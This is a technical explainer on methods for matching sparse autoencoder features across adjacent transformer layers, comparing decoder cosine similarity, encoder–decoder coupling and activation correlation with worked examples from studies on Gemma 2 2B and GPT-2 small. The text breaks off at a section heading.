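# Methods for matching sparse autoencoder features between adjacent transformer layers

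## What it means to match features across layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. To find out what those numbers stand for, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites the hidden state at one layer as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might become active on the word "panic" and another on mentions of Estonia.

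Each layer usually has its own autoencoder, and therefore its own dictionary of features, with no record of which feature at layer 6, if any, continues a given feature at layer 5. Feature matching pairs them up. The feature at the earlier layer is called the upstream feature, and the one at the later layer the downstream feature. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used matching to follow a "panic" feature through the first six layers of GPT-2 small. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, chained matches together to push a model towards or away from a topic at several layers at once.

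### Why a direction can survive from one layer to the next

Matching would be hopeless if every layer rebuilt the hidden state from scratch. Transformers don't work that way. A layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the state after layer $\ell$ is

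$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps.) Substituting the same formula for $h_{\ell-1}$, and so on down, turns $h_\ell$ into the token's initial vector plus everything that every block has added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

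Suppose that the residual stream after layer 5 has a component of 3 along a unit vector $v$ that represents "panic". Layer 6 adds a vector $u$, so the component along $v$ becomes $3 + u \cdot v$. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the component is still 3, and the feature persists unchanged. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) interprets each layer's effect using the cosine similarity between the layer's output and the residual stream, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If features are perpendicular to one another, a cosine of zero corresponds to writing a new feature, a positive cosine to strengthening an existing one, and a negative cosine to erasing one. The paper also predicts that the stream's length will grow with depth, because layers only add to it, so a feature that persists may have a different scale in the next layer.

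How much of a vector survives in later layers is an empirical question. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against reading too much into the fact that the stream is a sum. When a vector is added at one layer, all later blocks respond nonlinearly to the altered state, and the vector is not guaranteed to reach later layers intact. Balcells and colleagues raise a similar concern. Residual connections are a reason to expect related features at successive layers to point in similar directions, but the stream's internal organisation might drift, or even change abruptly, over several layers.

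Measurements for neighbouring layers are encouraging. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found cosine similarities above 95% between the hidden states of some successive late layers. But this compares whole states, and a few large shared components could keep the similarity high even if smaller features appeared or disappeared. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) tested individual features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They fitted a linear map from the upstream hidden state to the downstream one, then checked how well its predictions recovered the component along each downstream feature's direction. With layer 10 as the target, maps across one or four layers recovered a significant number of features almost perfectly, explaining over 95% of the variation. Maps across more layers did worse, as did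 maps to later target layers. The paper estimated that the linearly transported part of the residual stream occupied 2,198 of its 2,304 dimensions between adjacent layers, compared with 1,291 across ten layers. A linear map can rotate a direction, so the result shows that the information survives, but not that the downstream feature points the same way.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let $h$ be a hidden state with $d$ numbers. A sparse autoencoder with $F$ features computes

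$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature. The dot product of this direction with $h$, plus the feature's bias from $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, gives a pre-activation. The activation function $\sigma$ turns pre-activations into the activations $z$, most of which are zero. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction. The feature contributes this vector, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The decoder bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the same for every input.

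Training lowers the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while keeping few features active. The classic method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could reduce that penalty without using fewer features by making activations small and decoder columns long, so developers typically hold each column to length 1.

Three activation functions recur in work on matching. Take four features with pre-activations 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.0.

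- ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values. With $K = 2$ it leaves 2.0, 0.9, 0 and 0.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and passes a pre-activation through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold. With thresholds 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 it leaves 0, 0.9, 0 and 0.

In the JumpReLU example, the strongest input produced an activation of zero because its feature has a high threshold. Thresholds therefore contain information about scale that unit-length decoder directions lack. SAE Match, the permutation method from *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), moves this information into the weights.

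Sparse autoencoder dictionaries are large because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models encode far more features than they have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere little as long as few are active together. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, follow earlier work in using 16 features per hidden dimension. The autoencoders that Laptev and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 features for 2,304 dimensions. The GPT-2 small autoencoders have 24,576 features per layer, so there are about 604 million candidate pairs for every two adjacent layers.

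### Why the order of features is arbitrary

The order of features in a sparse autoencoder is arbitrary. If two features in a trained autoencoder swap their encoder rows, biases, thresholds and decoder columns, the reconstruction stays the same because it is a sum over features, and so does the training loss. All $F!$ orderings are therefore equally good, and the random initialization determines which one training produces. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count an autoencoder as having recovered the true dictionary, if one exists, when it has recovered it up to reordering and rescaling. Balagansky and colleagues tested pairing features by index, matching feature $i$ at one layer of Gemma 2 with feature $i$ at the next, and found that the weights of the paired features differed greatly.

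Two training runs often find different features, which is a bigger problem for matching than differences in feature order. According to Barez and colleagues, fewer than half of the features tend to recur when the same autoencoder is retrained on the same data from a different random seed, and rare features vary most. Some of the mismatch between two layers' dictionaries must therefore come from training noise, and would exist even if the layer between them did nothing.

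Features can be trained to correspond across layers from the start. Kaneko and colleagues train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, and they caution that the cruder approach of sharing one autoencoder across layers may miss what is specific to each layer. The large public releases mostly offer separately trained autoencoders. Neither method helps people who already have these, so they have to match features after training.

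### A score and a rule

Every matching method combines two choices that are easy to confuse, a similarity score and an assignment rule. The score $S_{ij}$ measures how similar upstream feature $i$ is to downstream feature $j$. The assignment rule then uses the table of scores to pair the features.

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its highest-scoring counterpart, $\arg\max_j S_{ij}$, and lets several features share one. Permutation matching pairs all features one to one, choosing the permutation $\pi$ that makes the total $\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$ as large as possible. Here are invented scores for three upstream features (U) and three downstream features (D):

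| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| U2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| U3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

And here are the pairs that come out:

| Assignment rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, searching from each upstream feature | U1–D1, U2–D1, U3–D2 |
| Nearest neighbour, searching from each downstream feature | U1–D1, U1–D2, U3–D3 |
| Permutation | U1–D2, U2–D1, U3–D3 |

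Permutation matching leaves out U1–D1, the highest-scoring pair in the table, because the best total that includes it is 1.65, and the chosen pairs total 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.70. It also pairs U3 with D3, which score only 0.20, because they are the only features left. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes more generally that when two autoencoders are matched one to one, a feature can be another's best available counterpart without being much like it.

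Most studies set a minimum score that a pair must reach to count as a match. Four outcomes are then possible. In a one-to-one match, an upstream and a downstream feature match only each other. In a split, one upstream feature matches several downstream features. In a merge, several upstream features match one downstream feature. An unmatched feature has no counterpart that reaches the minimum score.

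With a cutoff of 0.5, searching from upstream gives a merge of U1 and U2 into D1, while searching from downstream gives a split of U1 into D1 and D2. Permutation matching gives two one-to-one matches and leaves U3 and D3 unmatched. All three results come from the same table of scores, but each method limits what can be found, whatever the scores. A search from upstream gives each upstream feature at most one counterpart, so it can never find a split. For the same reason, a search from downstream can never find a merge, and a permutation can find neither. A count of splits therefore means little unless the matching rule is also given.

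Matching rules differ between papers. Balagansky and colleagues use a permutation, though they acknowledge that some features evidently do not fit one-to-one matching. Laptev and colleagues mostly search backwards, from a downstream feature to its most likely predecessor. Balcells and colleagues keep every pair whose correlation is above a cutoff, which allows features to split or merge. They show that the results depend heavily on the cutoff. Virtually no feature passes from one layer to the next at a cutoff of 1, while a substantial number of features have more than ten counterparts each at 0.2 or below.

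In this literature, "splitting" usually means that a larger dictionary trained at the same layer replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. This can look like splitting between layers. If the downstream autoencoder is more fine-grained, an upstream feature will appear to split even though the model itself has changed nothing.

### What the score compares

Matching scores are either data-free or data-based. Data-free scores use only the autoencoders' weights, and the simplest is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions. Data-based scores use activations recorded on text, for example the correlation between two features over millions of tokens. A data-free score takes little compute, but it relies on directions at the two layers being comparable. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, object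 that the two decoders learned to reconstruct different distributions of hidden states, a mismatch that does little harm between consecutive layers but much more across many layers.

The families can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity place no constraint on each other, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the hidden state perfectly. Two features can write in exactly the same direction but never be active on the same input, or write in perpendicular directions but always be active together in fixed proportion. The proof concerns autoencoders at the same layer, where directions are comparable by construction, so the two measures are unlikely to agree more reliably across layers. The proof shows only that such disagreement is possible and does not establish how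 often it occurs with real features.

### No answer key

When two scores disagree, nobody can look up which is right. Cao and colleagues posit a true semantic distance between any two features and then note that it is "not directly observable". Researchers fall back on four stand-ins:

- Agreement of descriptions: a language model reads short texts about what each feature responds to and judges whether they mean the same, which works only as well as the texts do (Balcells and colleagues found a feature described as "words related to padding or cushioning" that in fact detects the words "pad" and "pads").
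- Co-activation: matched features should be active on the same tokens, a fair test of a data-free method but a circular one for a method that picked its pairs by co-activation.
- Reconstruction: if the matches are right, feeding the upstream activations into the downstream decoder, reordered to fit, should approximate the downstream hidden state.
- Ablation: setting the upstream feature to zero should weaken or silence its downstream match, unless a sibling feature keeps the match active.

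A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another. For autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting both how many matched pairs reach a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

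## Cosine similarity of decoder directions

The simplest way to compare two features is to compare the directions they write. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of upstream feature $i$ and $d'_j$ the decoder direction of downstream feature $j$, each scaled to length 1. The similarity score is their dot product,

$$S_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j,$$

which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the two features write in the same direction, 0 when the directions are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A single matrix product, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} W'_{\mathrm{dec}}$, gives the score of every pair, and no text has to pass through the model.

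Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so even a modest cosine similarity can be far above chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.02, and the best of 16,000 random candidates would score about 0.08. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 24,576 candidates, the best would score about 0.14. A score of 0.3 is well beyond chance in both models, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

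### Searching backward and forward

Laptev and colleagues write their assignment rule as

$$T = \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\left(\mathrm{top}_k\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} W'_{\mathrm{dec}}\right)\right).$$

For each feature, $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The indicator function then turns every remaining positive score into a 1, which marks a match. With $k = 1$ this is nearest-neighbour matching, the version they mostly use. A larger $k$ can record several counterparts for one feature, but it assigns the same number to every feature, including those with only one real counterpart.

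Backward matching starts from a downstream feature and looks for its upstream source, while forward matching starts from an upstream feature and looks for its downstream counterpart. Laptev and colleagues prefer backward matching because forward matching is less useful for finding new or transformed features. In the previous section's invented scores, no upstream feature has D3 as its best counterpart, so a forward search misses it. A backward search includes D3, and its best score of only 0.20 suggests that the feature may be new.

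A stricter rule requires the two searches to agree. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares autoencoders for pruned language models, counts a pair mainly when each feature is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine is at least 0.7. In the invented table, only U1–D1 would qualify. U2's nearest neighbour is also D1, with a score of 0.80, but the rule excludes that pair because D1 scores higher with U1.

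Letting features share a counterpart may have little effect on average scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Their average cosine was only slightly higher under nearest-neighbour matching, which allows sharing, than under one-to-one matching. The features that gained were those whose best counterpart already had a partner. Autoencoders at different layers could behave differently, because features may actually split or merge between layers.

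### Do neighbouring layers share a basis?

A dot product between decoder directions from two layers is meaningful only if the same coordinates represent the same things in both layers. The residual stream makes this plausible but does not guarantee it.

Rotation weakens cosine matching only if the representation rotates between one layer and the next. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole stream, absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights and get a model that computes the same function. Both layers' decoder directions would then rotate together, leaving every cosine unchanged. However, there is good evidence that the representation also rotates between layers. The tuned lens, which reads a model's predictions from its intermediate layers, needs a separate fitted map for every layer because the basis changes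 with depth. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* also cites an analysis in which rotation dominated the early layers much more than the late ones, so cosine matching ought to be least reliable early in the model.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured the cumulative rotation of concept directions in seven models. It compared each concept's direction at the layer where it entered a region of the network with its direction at the layer where it left. The mean cosine similarity was 0.285. If the directions had not rotated at all, noise in the estimates would have lowered the mean only to about 0.97. Part of the difference between 0.285 and 0.97 is an artefact, because the 0.97 comes from layers where the signal is strongest, and directions at entry are noisier. Similarity also tended to be lower for regions that spanned more layers, so the mean is a poor estimate of the similarity from one layer to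 the next.

Small turns add up, however. A direction that turns by 15 degrees per layer, always in the same plane, has a cosine of 0.97 with its position one layer earlier and 0 with its position six layers earlier. Laptev and colleagues therefore compare only consecutive layers and chain the matches into what they call a flow graph. This tracks a direction that turns gradually, but each feature in the chain is only guaranteed to resemble the one before it.

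Their London example shows that a long chain can be hard to interpret. A feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is described as "mentions of London and its associated contexts", but other researchers had found that amplifying it strongly made the model write about fashion. Laptev and colleagues traced the feature backward and reached fashion-related features in the early layers. They concluded that the London feature contains the semantics of its predecessors. That would explain the text about fashion, but a chain whose matches had merely shifted from one topic to another would look much the same.

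Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity requires vectors that have the same number of dimensions and belong to the same space, and sometimes they don't. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, the attention autoencoders were trained on vectors with 2,048 numbers, whereas the residual-stream and MLP autoencoders use vectors with 2,304, so their dot product is undefined. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train new attention autoencoders for every layer, using the attention block's output just before the model adds it to the residual stream.

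### Does meaning follow direction?

Features with similar decoder directions often activate on the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two autoencoders for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine and the similarity of the features' activations had a coefficient of determination of 0.87, so each predicted the other well. This relationship may not hold below 0.5. It also may not hold between adjacent layers, because the two autoencoders in this comparison took the same hidden states as input, while autoencoders at adjacent layers take different ones.

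A near-perfect decoder match can still be useless, because the matched autoencoder feature may never activate when the true feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports an experiment in an artificial setting where the true features were known, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.90 as a match. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of the matches were inert in this way, compared with 77% in a degraded one. Some of the inert matches had a cosine of almost exactly 1. The difference between the two autoencoders suggests that training quality matters a great deal.

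The encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature becomes active. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the encoder direction has to detect the feature with as little interference as possible from overlapping features.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can make a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. Suppose feature $j$ has decoder direction (1, 0) and another feature of the same autoencoder has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). If $j$'s encoder direction were also (1, 0), each unit of the other feature's activation would add 0.6 to $j$'s pre-activation, and $j$ could become active when it shouldn't. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) prevents this interference because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. The cosine between $j$'s encoder and decoder directions is then 0.8.

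Autoencoders vary in how closely a feature's encoder and decoder directions align. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between the two. In Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, layer averages were about 0.8, but only about 0.55 in early layers. They were much lower at every depth in Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Decoder cosine should therefore be a better guide to what activates a feature in Gemma Scope than in Llama Scope, and in later layers than in early ones.

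### What unit length leaves out

Scaling every decoder direction to length 1 prevents a feature from being matched merely because its decoder column is long. It also removes any information about how strongly the feature tends to activate. Two JumpReLU features that write in the same direction would have a cosine similarity of 1 even if one had a low threshold and activated on passing mentions of a topic, while the other had a high threshold and activated only on passages almost entirely about that topic.

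Cosine similarity ignores scale, which seems to matter little for choosing pairs. When Laptev and colleagues folded threshold information back into the weights, it had almost no effect on the search for permutations, although it did help when they passed activations from one layer's autoencoder to the next. Scale matters when a match is used to transfer activations, because a downstream feature may need a larger activation than its upstream counterpart to represent the same content.

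### Would writing one feature trigger the other?

A related score replaces the downstream decoder with the downstream encoder. Suppose that upstream feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and that its contribution $z_i d_i$ reaches the next layer unchanged. If $e'_j$ is the encoder direction of downstream feature $j$, the contribution adds $z_i\,(e'_j \cdot d_i)$ to $j$'s pre-activation. The table of these couplings for all pairs is

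$$M = W'_{\mathrm{enc}}\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad M_{ji} = e'_j \cdot d_i.$$

Kaneko and colleagues call it the feature correspondence matrix. Researchers also use this kind of product with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP block, to find which features at one layer contribute to a feature at another.

Decoder cosine measures how similar the directions are in which two features write, while the encoder–decoder product measures whether writing the upstream feature would push the downstream one towards activating. Suppose the downstream feature is $j$ from the two-dimensional example and the upstream feature writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their decoder cosine is 0.6, which would pass many cutoffs, but the encoder–decoder product is 0, so writing the upstream feature does nothing to activate $j$.

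The product seems better suited to tracing a computation, but it has weaknesses. Encoder directions don't have length 1, so downstream features with long encoder directions get large values with every upstream feature. This distorts a forward search, which compares different downstream features, but not a backward search, which uses the same encoder direction for every candidate. Kaneko and colleagues point out that the matrix of products also omits the biases and TopK's choice of which features stay active on a given input, and they treat it as a summary of potential coupling. It would similarly omit a JumpReLU threshold, which the upstream feature's contribution may not be enough to clear. The product also leaves out anything the attention block or MLP does with the upstream feature.

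In ordinary autoencoders, the couplings are also widely spread. Kaneko and colleagues found that an upstream feature's five strongest couplings made up, on average, only 21% of its total coupling in GPT-2 small and 24% in Gemma 2 2B, ignoring signs. By an entropy-based measure, a typical feature's coupling was as spread out as if it were shared equally among 51 downstream features in GPT-2 small and 43 in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these couplings may be only the slight overlap that any two directions have in a crowded space.

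### Tracing features to their sources in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues ran the main tests of decoder cosine across layers. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream and MLP autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have JumpReLU activations, together with their own attention autoencoders. A feature found after a layer could have come from three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's MLP or the output of its attention block. For each of these they took the highest cosine between the feature's decoder direction and any decoder direction there, giving the scores $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$. They interpret the scores as follows:

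| Score with previous residual stream | Scores with MLP and attention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | The feature existed before and the layer passed it on |
| High | At least one high | The MLP or attention processed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | The MLP or attention may have created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Cosine cannot easily explain the feature |

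The cutoffs for "high" and "low" scores differ by layer, and a feature's classification can depend on them. In one of the paper's examples, a layer 7 feature about particle physics measurements scored 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its best match in the previous residual stream, a feature about detecting dark matter. Laptev and colleagues classify it as processed, meaning that the MLP added something to an existing feature. If 0.30 counts as low, however, the table would classify the feature as created by the MLP. In one of their steering experiments, they cut a chain wherever the residual score fell below 0.5, which would have cut this one.

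They then tested whether the scores agree with activations. They drew 250 samples from each of four datasets (general web text, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code) and picked 5 random tokens from each sample. For every feature active on one of these tokens, they checked whether its best match in each of the three places was also active. They sorted the features into eight groups by which matches were active, such as "From RES" for only the previous residual stream and "From MLP & ATT" for only the MLP and attention. The largest group was "From nowhere", for features with no active match.

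If cosine similarity reflects shared activity, groups that differ in whether the attention match is active should also differ in their attention scores. For each layer and dataset, Laptev and colleagues compared every pair of groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other. They counted a difference when the p-value was below 0.001. "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differed in their attention scores in 100% of the tests. But they also differed in their residual scores in 67% of tests and in their MLP scores in 72%, even though those matches had the same status in both groups. Cosine similarity clearly contains information about which features are active together, mixed with other information. The tests also compare whole groups, whose scores can overlap a lot even when the difference between them is reliable, so they don't show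 how often a particular score would give the right answer for a particular feature.

A feature's origin can also vary between tokens. A feature found in the "From ATT" group had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT". Features of uncertain origin dominated layers 0 to 5. In the last ten layers, the share of features coming only from the previous residual stream grew, and after layer 18 the share coming only from the MLP fell, so the later layers seem to create fewer new features.

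The results for Llama Scope were broadly similar, including the division of the model into three stages. Attention was a much more common source there, so Laptev and colleagues suspected that they had not trained their own attention autoencoders for Gemma well enough. The groups were also slightly harder to tell apart by their scores, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's architecture or to Llama Scope's training with TopK before its conversion to JumpReLU. Another possible cause, based on Liu and Deng's measurements, is that encoder and decoder directions may be further apart in Llama Scope, in which case similar decoder directions should be weaker evidence that two features are active together.

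### Removing the matched predecessor

Features can be active together without one depending on the other, so Laptev and colleagues also intervened in the model. They removed a matched predecessor from the hidden state and checked whether the downstream feature was still active at the end of the layer. For a set of features with activations $a_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i a_i d_i.$$

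With $r = 0$ it subtracts the whole contribution of those features, and with $r$ between 0 and 1 it subtracts only part of it. The experiment used 5 random tokens from each of 35 web texts and up to 25 features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, giving 13,106 active features in total. It excluded the "From nowhere" group, which had no active predecessor to remove.

The experiment compared four ways of choosing the predecessor. The top-1 method took the feature with the highest decoder cosine. The top-5 method took the five highest and removed them all. A third method picked one of those five at random, and a fourth took the partner assigned by a permutation. The main measure was the share of cases with an active predecessor in which the downstream feature became inactive. A second measure, one minus the ratio of the new activation to the old, captured partial drops.

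The random pick did much worse than top-1. This is the most useful comparison in the experiment because it shows that order matters even among five candidates that all resemble the downstream feature more than thousands of others do. Removing five features instead of one made little difference when the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output. It mattered more when a residual predecessor was active together with one from the MLP or attention, which suggests that top-1 was missing some causes. Laptev and colleagues drew no separate conclusion about the permutation from this test. They plotted the success rates but did not state them in the text, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

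The experiment also showed that a single match can be incomplete. Removing one predecessor had the largest effect when it was the only active one. When several were active, deactivating the downstream feature usually required removing all of them. Even with all of them removed, the feature was in many cases about as likely to stay active as to become inactive. Laptev and colleagues mention interactions between tokens through attention, and information built up over many earlier layers, as possible reasons it stayed active.

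Geometry also partly guarantees success in this test. If the rest of the layer does not react, subtracting $a_i d_i$ from the stream lowers the downstream feature's pre-activation by $a_i\,(e'_j \cdot d_i)$, where $e'_j \cdot d_i$ is again the encoder–decoder product. If a feature's encoder and decoder directions are close, as they tend to be in Gemma Scope, an upstream feature with a high decoder cosine will usually have a high product too, so removing it will lower the pre-activation. The result is good evidence that the stream carries the feature from one layer to the next in roughly the same direction, but weaker evidence that cosine can find predecessors that act in some other way.

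### The poor early results on GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues had tried the same score on adjacent layers of GPT-2 small a few months earlier. They noted possible drift and also that the measure is "static", meaning it does not depend on the data passing through the model. Early results were "not promising", and they switched to measures based on activations. They published no figures for the cosine, so it is hard to know how badly it performed or by what standard they judged it.

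Matching features by cosine similarity is probably harder in GPT-2 small. Its autoencoders have 32 features for every dimension of the hidden state, compared with about 7 for the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, so more features must crowd into each region of the space and wrong candidates will score higher. GPT-2 small also has 12 layers to Gemma's 26. If each layer does a larger share of the model's computation, directions may change more between layers. No comparison of the two models directly supports either point, however, and cosine similarity can still be informative in GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that decoder similarity agreed with activation similarity in GPT-2 autoencoders, though these were much smaller and came from a single layer.

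The difference in aims seems more important. Laptev and colleagues wanted the one feature that best explains where another came from. Balcells and colleagues wanted a graph of all the relationships between features, including cases where two upstream features resemble the inputs of a logic gate. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 features were active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Cosine is poorly suited to finding such relationships because it is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish "A is active whenever B is" from "B is active whenever A is", and because two directions can each be far from a third that they produce together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a cosine cutoff of 0.7 would miss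 most of the strong joint effects in a small model, Pythia-160M. Balcells and colleagues found cosine "less useful on its own" and suggested that combining it with activation statistics might work better than either alone.

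## Correlation of activations on shared text

After getting poor results with decoder directions, Balcells and colleagues looked for features that are active on the same tokens. They ran a large sample of text through the model and, at every token, passed each layer's hidden state to that layer's autoencoder. This gave every feature a record of activations, most of them zero. The records of an upstream and a downstream feature cover the same tokens in the same order, so a simple statistic can measure how well they agree.

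### Four scores from one table of counts

Balcells and colleagues use four similarity scores. Three of them depend only on whether each feature is active:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency is the share of the upstream feature's active tokens on which the downstream feature is active too.
- Necessity is the share of the downstream feature's active tokens on which the upstream feature is active too.

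The fourth, Pearson correlation, also takes account of how strongly the features activate. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the activations of the upstream and downstream features on token $t$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

The correlation is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It is normally computed over every token, including those on which one or both features are inactive. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026), which compares features of different language models, keeps the zero activations because leaving out tokens that activate only one of the two features would hide real disagreements between them.

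Suppose that a sample of 10,000 tokens gives these invented counts for one pair of features:

| | Downstream active | Downstream inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream active | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Upstream inactive | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

At least one feature is active on 110 tokens, so the Jaccard similarity is 40/110, or 0.36. Sufficiency is 40/100 = 0.40 and necessity is 40/50 = 0.80. For the Pearson correlation, count every activation as 1 and every non-activation as 0. The formula then becomes

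$$r = \frac{10{,}000 \times 40 - 100 \times 50}{\sqrt{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 50 \times 9{,}950}} \approx 0.56.$$

Necessity is twice sufficiency here, which suggests that the downstream feature is a narrower version of the upstream one. Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity can't show this because they are symmetric. For features this rare, the Pearson correlation of the zeros and ones is close to the square root of necessity times sufficiency, which is 0.57 in this example. Balcells and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency scores close to 1 to look for relations that resemble AND and OR gates.

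Necessity and sufficiency can be high for unrelated features. An upstream feature active on 99% of tokens will have a necessity of about 0.99 even for an unrelated downstream feature. Pearson correlation subtracts the overlap expected by chance, so it would be close to 0 for that pair.

### Ten million tokens through GPT-2 small

The main study of this kind, by Balcells and colleagues, covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer has 24,576 features, so the 11 pairs of adjacent layers give more than 6 billion pairs of features to score. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model. This produced about 3 trillion activations, which they considered too many to store.

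They didn't need to store them, because Pearson correlation depends on the activations only through a few totals:

$$r = \frac{N\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{\sqrt{N\sum x^2 - (\sum x)^2}\,\sqrt{N\sum y^2 - (\sum y)^2}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. For one pair of layers at a time, they ran a batch of 32 sequences of 128 tokens, added the batch's contribution to each running total, and moved on to the next batch. A single matrix product gives a batch's contribution to $\sum xy$ for all 604 million pairs of features between two layers. The same product, applied to zeros and ones, counts the tokens on which both features are active, which is what the other three scores need. Only after the last batch did they compute the scores themselves.

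To turn activations into zeros and ones, they counted a feature as active when its activation was at least 20% of its maximum over a set of 17.5 million tokens. A single absolute cutoff would not have worked, because the maxima vary so widely that some features would never reach it while others would almost always exceed it. With the 20% rule, a feature with a maximum of 50 counts as active at 10 or above, and one with a maximum of 5 at 1 or above. But the rule depends on each feature's strongest token. If one unusual token raised the first feature's maximum to 100, activations between 10 and 20 would no longer count as active. Pearson correlation avoids this problem because it uses the raw activations.

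The four scores for all pairs fill about 100 gigabytes. Most are close to zero, and Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to 0. The project's summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes the approach as a way to estimate how many features each layer passes on with little computation. It takes less computation than intervening on features one at a time, but far more than multiplying two decoder matrices.

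### Rare features and the size of the sample

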